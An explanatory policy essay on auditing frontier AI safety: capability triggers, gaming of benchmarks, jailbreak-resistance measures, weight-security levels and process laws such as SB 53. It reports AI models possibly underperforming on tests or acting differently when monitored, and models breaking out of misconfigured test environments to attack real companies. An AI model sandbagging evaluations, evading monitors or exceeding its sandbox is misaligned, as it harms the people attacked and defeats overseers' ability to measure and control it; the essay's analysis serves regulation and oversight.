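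The verdict depends on which company's limit is used. Anthropic's policy set the limit at double the expected rate of progress, and OpenAI's set it at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind's gave no number and required progress to be "substantially accelerating". Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's limit because it was the least demanding, and they argued that all three companies had therefore implicitly accepted it. At 2.66, Mythos Preview was under OpenAI's limit but above Anthropic's.

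They defend the choice by calculating that three months at five times the trend yields 15 months of normal progress, 12 more than usual, and that a year at twice the trend yields 24 months, also 12 more than usual. But the two limits match only at those speeds and durations. A company that improved at four times the trend for a whole year would make four years of progress without ever setting off the five-times trigger.

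Anthropic's version might not have applied to Mythos Preview either. It describes doubling as two years of progress in one, and the fast stretch had lasted only 134 days, although the policy also covers expected rates. The policy also requires that automated research could plausibly have caused much of the speedup. An auditor can calculate a rate from scores and dates but would need internal records to find the cause, and the company could attribute the speedup to more staff or chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever the cause.

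A company can also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. If a new model gained 21 points in 91 days, its rate would be 84.2 points a year, above the limit of 81.8. Releasing the same model three days later would bring the rate down to 81.5. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date on which a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may have to check that date.

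### Rewards for a low score

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, and the best-known ways of gaming benchmarks raise scores. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may exploit a fault in the test, as frontier models did in cases Ulurmak and Kurban cite from the testing group METR. Inflated scores on a dangerous-capability test would set off a trigger too early, which is inconvenient but safe.

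A trigger is also subject to Goodhart's law, but it rewards low scores, because they postpone costly duties. A developer could lower the score by using a poor harness or making little effort at elicitation. It could also train the model to fail at the tested task while leaving related skills intact. A model that never attacked a network resembling The Last Ones would avoid the trigger even if it could attack others.

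Testing safeguards raises a similar problem, since developers can concentrate on the ones that regulators test. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a general version of this problem for AI systems in training. They assume that a system divides limited effort among several qualities and that its evaluators measure only some of them. If the evaluation influences the system at all, the system will put too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

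The model comes from the economics of employment but also applies to a developer. Suppose two dangers are equally serious, a test covers only one, and the developer cares equally about the test score and real safety. If results grow with the square root of effort, the developer will spend 80% of its effort on the tested danger and 20% on the other, although an even split would be best. The proof establishes that the developer will put too much effort into the tested danger, but not how much too much, which depends on how much it cares about the score.

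A model may also lower its own score without anyone at the company intending it. Developers' recent reports note that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anterola and colleagues discuss trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models help experts plan work with biological agents. Claude Opus 4 raised the experts' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. It may have been worse at the task, the difference may have been noise, or the model may have recognized the trial and held back. Without confidence intervals, it is also unclear whether Opus 4.5's true factor was below 2.

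Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning, but that method is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at leaving things out of it when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes came faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that the study also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

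This evidence gives more reason to doubt low scores than high ones, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. It doesn't prove that a particular model hid a dangerous skill.

### Private tests, independent testers and margins

A regulator can address most of these weaknesses. If it keeps the test tasks secret and changes them often, developers can't train a model to fail them. Secrecy makes auditing harder, though, because a developer that disputes a result can't repeat the test, and the public has to trust the tester. Several approved testers could use the same secret tasks and check each other's results.

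Independent testers have no reason to want a low score. AISI and NIST's AI center already test models from several companies, with safeguards switched off where the developer allows it. These testers may still know less than the developer about how to elicit a model's full capabilities. The developer could help with that while the testers choose the tasks and score the results.

More attempts reduce chance errors only for the network tested. Three hundred failures on The Last Ones don't show whether the model would also fail on a network with different weaknesses. Spreading the same 300 attempts over ten networks would give less certainty about each but a much better idea of what the model can do in general.

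A regulator could also leave a safety margin by setting the trigger below the level it considers dangerous. If the trigger had been an average of 16 steps instead of a complete attack, it would have applied to Opus 4.6 in February, two months before any model completed the attack. The average also uses more information than a count of complete attacks, because a model that reaches step 31 scores higher than one that stops at step 2.

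The margin has to allow for progress between tests. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. Even at the February pace, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 between tests six months apart. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model can improve without getting a new name, so the rule should require a new test after any substantial further training.

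A margin is least useful against a model that underperforms on purpose, because a tester who suspects this doesn't know how much the test understates the model's ability. A bank's capital buffer, by contrast, covers an error of known size.

### Measuring the strength of safeguards

Capability tests can't serve as a safety floor, however good they become, because a floor has to measure the protections around a model. A developer doesn't make the public safer by getting a lower score unless it has really removed the dangerous skill, and a very capable model may be safe if its protections are strong enough.

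The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is a poor measure of how well it resists a determined attacker, who can keep asking. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the task a few times. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend that testers report results for a number of attempts fixed in advance.

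A better measure is the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. Ratings for safes already work this way. A TL-30 rating means the door withstood professional testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. For an AI model, a regulator could hire experts to look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, and count the hours they need. The rule might require that it take at least 100 expert hours to find a jailbreak that works on most of a secret list of dangerous requests.

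The time experts need to defeat a safeguard is closer to a floor than anything else in capability testing. It is measured in hours, an outsider can measure it, and two companies' results are comparable if the same experts test both. Like a capital ratio, it also measures something that protects people, because a safeguard that takes 100 hours to defeat deters many attackers, whatever they plan to do with the model.

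Chance affects these tests too. If experts find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, testers need about 300 hours without a success to be 95% confident that the average time to find one is at least 100 hours. That average also depends on who the experts are. A newcomer might find nothing in a month, while someone who broke the previous version might find a jailbreak in an afternoon. A regulator could use a standing panel and have it periodically retest an older model to check whether the panel has become faster.

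An attacker who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and others then need only minutes to use it, whereas a burglar who has opened one safe still needs time to open the next. A floor of 100 hours would therefore need a second requirement, such as a maximum time for the developer to detect and block a jailbreak. Attackers may also use AI to search for jailbreaks, which would make it easier each year to match the same number of expert hours.

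Besides testing refusals, testers could apply for access under false identities to see how many get through, and run disguised attacks to see how many the developer's monitoring misses. Anterola and colleagues calculated that a developer would have to cut criminals' effective use of a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of the public level. Identity checks that let in 10% of criminals, combined with monitoring that missed 15% of their attacks, would cut it to exactly 1.5%. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a criminal who can fool the identity check is probably also better at hiding an attack. Auditors should therefore have the same people try to get past both.

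These measures cover only misuse by people. If the model itself acts against its instructions, testers have no jailbreak to time. They could instead have a model attempt harmful actions and measure the share that monitoring stops, but AISI's December findings suggest that this share will fall unless monitoring improves.

No test can show that 100 hours is enough, because that depends on how many attackers there are, how patient they are and how much damage they could do. A legislator would have to choose the number by convention, as the Basel Committee did with 8%. A minimum chosen this way could still stop companies from undercutting each other if they all had to meet it.

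Developers that publish their weights could not meet such a floor, since users can strip out the safeguards and, as AISI points out, the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3's weights, so the model's refusals would count for almost nothing under the floor, although its single complete attack would have triggered it. A legislator would have to either ban the release of weights for models above the trigger or exempt open models from the floor. An exemption would soon matter, since AISI found in July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

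## Security levels for model weights

A safeguard that takes experts 100 hours to defeat protects people only while the developer runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, as anyone can with a model whose weights are published.

Stealing a model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who had the weights could have run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

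The danger added by a theft of model weights depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in cyber capability, so a stolen frontier model might give criminals a head start of about a few months. Protecting weights serves no purpose once a developer has published them, so a security floor would apply only to closed models.

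### Five levels, from amateurs to states

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
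| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no outside connection, eight independent layers |

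To decide which controls each level needs, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each one was for each group of attackers. RAND put the defense against each attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight kinds of attack scored 1 for everyone below the leading state hackers, so the first three levels don't need defenses against them. RAND adjusted the lists of controls after further rounds of expert comments.

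The 32 experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator could therefore defend a floor at SL3 much more easily than one at SL5.

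In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements meant to bring it within reach by 2028 or 2029. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft adds requirements to an existing US government catalog of security controls, so an organization that already follows the catalog can see what is new. It focuses on work that takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special chips.

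A security level doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed, however precisely it describes the attacker. An SL4 system should "likely thwart most standard operations" by groups that can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. Two assessors could agree that a system stops 95% of attempts and still disagree about whether it meets SL4, because such groups can keep trying.

### Checking the controls or attacking them

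The simplest way to verify a security level is to check each control on its list. An auditor can check whether staff need a hardware key to reach the weights and whether the data center logs its visitors. Two auditors with the same access would usually agree on such items, but they might disagree on whether two layers of security are independent, for example if the same administrator can switch off both.

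The percentage of required controls a company has completed is easy to audit, but it would be a poor measure of security. RAND stresses that extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Even if a company had completed every control on the checklist, a forgotten copy of the weights on an unprotected server would make most of them irrelevant. A company with 95% of the controls may therefore be as easy to steal from as one with 60%, if both have the same gap. Bank capital is different because an extra dollar of it can absorb a loss from any source.

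The alternative is to hire skilled attackers (a red team) to try to break in. RAND includes this in its lists, with an elite outside team at SL3 and repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. A successful attack shows that the company has a weakness, whatever its checklist shows, while a failed one shows only that this team found no way in with the time, money and permissions it had.

A red team is most informative about the lower levels, where the testers can be at least as skilled as the real attackers. No company can hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate a state's attack. RAND's definition of SL5 reflects this by requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

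Test results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Attackers' AI tools also improve, so a company that withstood AI-assisted testers in the summer might not withstand them in December.

A regulator could combine the two methods, using the checklist to find missing controls and the red team to find controls that don't work. It could also require one control that comes with a unit. RAND's SL4 list and the SL5 draft both include physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The shortest time in which a thief could copy a model over the network is then

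minimum copying time = size of the weights / maximum outgoing rate

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. An auditor could measure the size of the weights and the data limit, and a law could set a minimum copying time of, say, 20 days.

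Like capital, this limit helps even against a break-in that nobody foresaw. But it doesn't stop a thief from carrying out a storage drive, and it restricts the service the company can sell. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second is enough for about 250,000 tokens per second, and a popular model may need more. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

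### What an ordinary security certificate attests

Technology companies already pay for outside security audits because large customers ask for them. The two most common results are a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organization has a system for assessing its security risks, choosing controls, and reviewing the results.

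Both are useful evidence that a company follows routine security practices, such as removing the access of people who have left. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that these basics matter. But the company decides which systems the audit covers and has much freedom in choosing its controls. An AI developer could obtain a valid certificate for its customer service platform while leaving the computers that hold its weights outside the audit. Neither document shows that the company could withstand an attack by a criminal group or a state.

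US defense contracting has something closer to a floor. The standard NIST SP 800-171 sets requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and RAND's SL3 list includes its measures "or equivalent". The Pentagon's certification program, CMMC, tests contractors at its middle level on 110 of these requirements and scores them out of 110 points. A contractor with at least 88 points can receive a conditional certificate if the gaps are minor, but it must close them within 180 days.

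CMMC has the main parts of a capital rule, including a common minimum, a numerical score, assessors who follow the same method, and the possible loss of a contract for lacking the required certificate. Its requirements weren't written for model weights, and its scoring has the weakness of any checklist, but a regulator could adapt the program by adding RAND's controls for weights and a compulsory red team. No other candidate for an AI safety floor could borrow so much from an existing audit profession. Auditors would examine locks, logs and networks, as they already do for other clients, and wouldn't have to estimate how many criminals might use a model or whether it was hiding its abilities.

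### The minimums that companies and laws name

Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's scale. Its 2025 versions recommended controls in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The framework ties minimum security levels to capability thresholds, but the company decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

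In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put protections in place for Claude Opus 4 at "ASL-3", a level on its own scale. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but SL3 covers insiders, while Anthropic's standard at the time excluded the most sophisticated insiders. Two companies could therefore each report reaching "level 3" after preparing for different attackers.

OpenAI's framework is harder still to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) looked for measurable thresholds for whether a company's defenses were strong enough for a model's risks, and found no quantitative threshold for security in the OpenAI framework it scored. An auditor could still check that OpenAI had the security measures it describes, but not whether they reached a stated strength. The paper scored what the companies' documents promise, which may differ from what the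 companies do.

A draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final code of July 2025 dropped the reference. It instead requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, but the code omits RAND's list of controls, so signatories have more room to decide what security is enough.

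California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but it doesn't specify which attackers those protections must stop or what level of security they must meet. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promised strong security and fell slightly short could therefore be in more legal trouble than one that promised little.

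Outsiders know little about which security levels companies have reached. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, offers only the speaker's estimate of where the developers stand, because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 was a self-assessment. RAND doesn't certify anyone, and it describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed account of a company's defenses would help attackers, but an auditor could publish the grade and keep the evidence confidential.

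### The break-in at Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, staff administration and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations.

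*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and then turned to a supplier's product. If so, the result of any test-based floor would depend on the test's scope, because a red team told to test only Anthropic's own software would have reported that the defenses held. The measured time also depends on when the clock starts, since the whole effort would have taken days and the successful part less than 12 hours.

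A law that relied on red teams would have to fix the scope of their tests in advance and include suppliers. RAND's lists include suppliers. SL2 requires a review of their security, and SL3 requires it to match the company's own. The intrusion doesn't show that Anthropic falls below SL3 for its weights, because a developer can protect its weights well and its salary records badly, provided that nobody can get from the records to the weights. The intrusion isn't good evidence that the weights are safe either, because there is no public account of how hard Cathedral tried to reach them.

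The parties still dispute the details. Chowdhary reports that Cathedral's report was a draft and that nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

Messages about unreleased models can be valuable even to someone who never gets the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. A thief would need to move terabytes of data to steal a frontier model's weights, but an employee can pass on an important insight in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

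### Harm without a theft

Most people who misuse a model don't need its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people tried to use Claude for scams, surveillance, cyberattacks and other operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A company could protect its weights at SL5 and still sell all of these users access to the model.

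Limiting access to vetted customers helps only if the vetting works. In April 2026 a small group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), the group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. A weight-security grade doesn't cover this kind of breach, because the group used a dangerous model without stealing its weights. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

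Models have also caused harm through their own actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests as simulated exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

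None of these incidents involved stolen weights, so Anthropic could have had a perfect grade for weight protection throughout. The strictest level, SL5, might have prevented them as a side effect, because an SL5 network has no internet connection. But these tests took place in a partner's environment, where the grade of Anthropic's own network would not have helped. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

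An auditor could require that a test environment have no working route to the internet, which would be easy to verify. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But Semafor reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test by finding and exploiting flaws, then broke into at least five companies. To verify isolation against a model like that, an auditor would need a red team that attacks from inside the test environment.

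A model can't be isolated from the internet during a test that requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In such tests, safety depends on monitoring and on how the model behaves.

Anthropic has tried to measure that behavior. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates have a unit and could in principle support a floor, but Anthropic is cautious about them because the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Nobody yet knows how close the same models' rate would be to 30% if the company were real.

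## Requirements on developers' processes

When regulators can't measure how safe a product is, they often regulate how its maker works. A process requirement is a duty to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the results. For example, a law could require a developer to test every model for dangerous skills, record the results and have a named executive approve the release. A developer that found a serious danger, recorded it and released the model anyway would have met this requirement, as long as the executive approved the release.

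Most duties in current AI safety laws are requirements on developers' processes. An auditor can check many of them without estimating how likely a catastrophe is, so they are easier to enforce than a cap on expected harm.

### Regulating the plan

In 2003 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation. A regulator who wants cleaner air can require every factory to install a certain filter, or can limit the smoke that leaves the chimney. Requiring a filter works if the factories are similar, and a limit works if inspectors can measure smoke cheaply. If neither is true, Coglianese and Lazer argue, the regulator may do better to make each firm study its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records. The firm usually knows those hazards much better than the state does.

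Food safety law regulates companies' processes because inspectors can't test every sausage and meat plants differ too much for one set of instructions. US plants must identify the points where bacteria could get in or survive, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they meet them. Frontier AI has the same two problems. Nobody can measure in advance the harm a model will cause, and a fixed list of safeguards could be out of date within months.

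Some evidence suggests that planning rules work. The economist Lori Bennear studied state laws that made US factories plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, but the difference faded after about six years. Perhaps planning drew managers' attention to cheap improvements, which eventually ran out. A duty to plan may also lead an AI developer to find cheap improvements, such as a fix to its monitoring, but it is much less likely to make the developer delay a profitable model.

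Bennear could measure the effect because US factories already had to report their releases in pounds. AI has no such record, so legislators will have trouble telling whether their process requirements made models safer.

The best-known weakness of these rules is that companies can complete the paperwork without making anything safer. BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, although none live there. US regulators had accepted the plan before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. In Britain, BAE Systems prepared a safety case (a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) for the Nimrod military aircraft, with a second company as independent adviser. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the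 aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise.

### What inspectors could check under each set of rules

An inspector can ask whether a safety plan exists, whether the company followed it, and whether it is good enough. Anyone can confirm on the company's website that a plan exists. An inspector needs internal records and access to staff to find out whether the company followed it. Judging whether the plan is good enough also requires a standard, and AI law mostly doesn't set one.

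The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework describing how they approach a list of topics, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), they must also update the framework every year, report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

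New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul found the original bill not specific enough. The amended law gives broad rulemaking powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, so New York could add detail later without passing another law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's law has similar duties and also requires a yearly independent audit.

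A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must divide each major risk into measurable levels, state which levels it considers acceptable, and hold back a model whose risk is too high. It must also send the European Commission a report on each new model. The company proposes the levels but must justify them, and the Commission can decide that they don't satisfy the AI Act.

The US federal government has only a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside evaluator that also checks them, and a board committee that oversees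 the other three. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step toward self-regulation but says it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

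Australia has announced duties for AI developers but has not yet published a bill. The announcement came after an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, adds that they would also have to manage serious risks, publish frameworks and keep their practices up to date, but that the thresholds and penalties are unsettled. Until there is a bill, it is unclear whether the strong standards Albanese promised will set a minimum or only require developers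 to have a plan.

The table sorts the main duties by what an inspector could verify.

| Duty | Where | What an inspector could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois, Australia (planned) | The document exists and covers the required topics |
| Follow the framework | California, New York, Illinois | The company did what it promised, if the promise is specific enough |
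| Report incidents by a deadline | California, New York, Illinois, EU, Australia (planned) | Reports arrived on time, but not that the company noticed every incident |
| Have outsiders check models or controls | Illinois, EU (with exceptions), Joint Commitment, Australia (planned) | The check took place, and what it found |
| Keep risk at an acceptable level | EU | The risk is within limits that the company proposed and the Commission can reject |

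### The gap in California's law

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to make 300 attempts at a simulated cyberattack before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If the first makes 290 attempts and the second makes 10, California could fine the first for breaking its own framework, while the second has probably complied despite testing far less.

This gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace numbers with vague wording, which makes the framework harder to audit. Stelling and colleagues, who scored companies' frameworks for the organization SaferAI, found that most use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. Companies chose that wording before SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't cause it, but the law doesn't discourage it. The fine is also small for these companies, which each have revenue of more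 than $500 million a year. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3% of turnover.

SB 53 imposes some obligations that a company can't define for itself. A developer breaks the law if its framework omits a required topic or if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the California Legislature's stated intent in *California SB 53* (2025) is "to create more transparency", rather than to set a level of safety. The text adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

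California may also struggle to find out whether a company has kept its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### What twelve companies promise

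The testing group METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in a review updated in December 2025. It found many common elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, safeguards for released models, and conditions for halting development or release. Policies that cover the same topics can still set different limits, just as two banks can both have a policy on bad loans and hold very different amounts of capital.

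Stelling and colleagues went further and scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion. Overall, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

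| Part of the framework | Median score | Best peer practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The companies scored worst on some of the requirements for a floor. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could decline together without any of them breaking a promise.

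Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so an overall score of 34% doesn't mean that a company is a third of the way to being safe. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgment. They took the criteria largely from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the scorers. Someone with a different view of good risk management might have chosen different criteria.

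The totals also depend on the weights. The published figures are consistent with equal weights for the four parts. If so, a company with median scores could go from 18% to about 32%, almost level with Anthropic, just by adopting its peers' best governance promises, such as a risk officer, internal audits and a board committee. It wouldn't have to change any tests or safeguards. Better governance may well lead to better safeguards later, but the score would rise even if it didn't.

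The Joint Commitment includes several of these governance measures. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so the agreement could improve practice at any signatories among them. It could also raise their scores quickly, because a company can set up a committee much faster than it can learn to contain a dangerous model.

### How Anthropic rewrote its limit

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its protections weren't ready. It cited both the fear that less careful rivals would set the pace and technical problems. Tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a rule that depended on the threshold was hard to apply. Some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable states, were also likely to be impossible for any one company to achieve.

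Anthropic replaced the old limit, which was self-imposed but close to a floor, with a process requirement. It promised to report regularly on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them. It described these goals as targets, not firm commitments. An inspector can verify that a report came out on time but has no fixed level of protection to check the report against.

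The revision may have been sensible, since a company that learns its tests can't support a limit should be able to change the limit, and Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that other frameworks had also weakened, and that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is justified.

SB 53 requires such a record. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. It could therefore weaken a promise it expected to break, publish a plausible reason and avoid the fine. A bank, by contrast, would have to persuade a regulator to lower the 8% minimum. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with the California law, so the public also has to know which document is enforceable.

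### Whether process rules produce safety

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach of California's SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions. In return, they must disclose evidence that the state can check and later laws can build on. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California agency that receives reports under the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes disclosure, which California chose over direct limits on capability, as a foundation for future policy.

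Banking developed in this order too. US banks filed regular returns long before they faced an enforceable capital ratio. But supervisors could add up and compare those returns because the banks all used the same form. If every AI developer reports its own tests against its own thresholds, legislators won't be able to work out what minimum to set, even from a large collection of reports. The argument from evidence therefore supports standardized reporting better than it supports SB 53 as it stands. Ziosi and colleagues themselves treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide.

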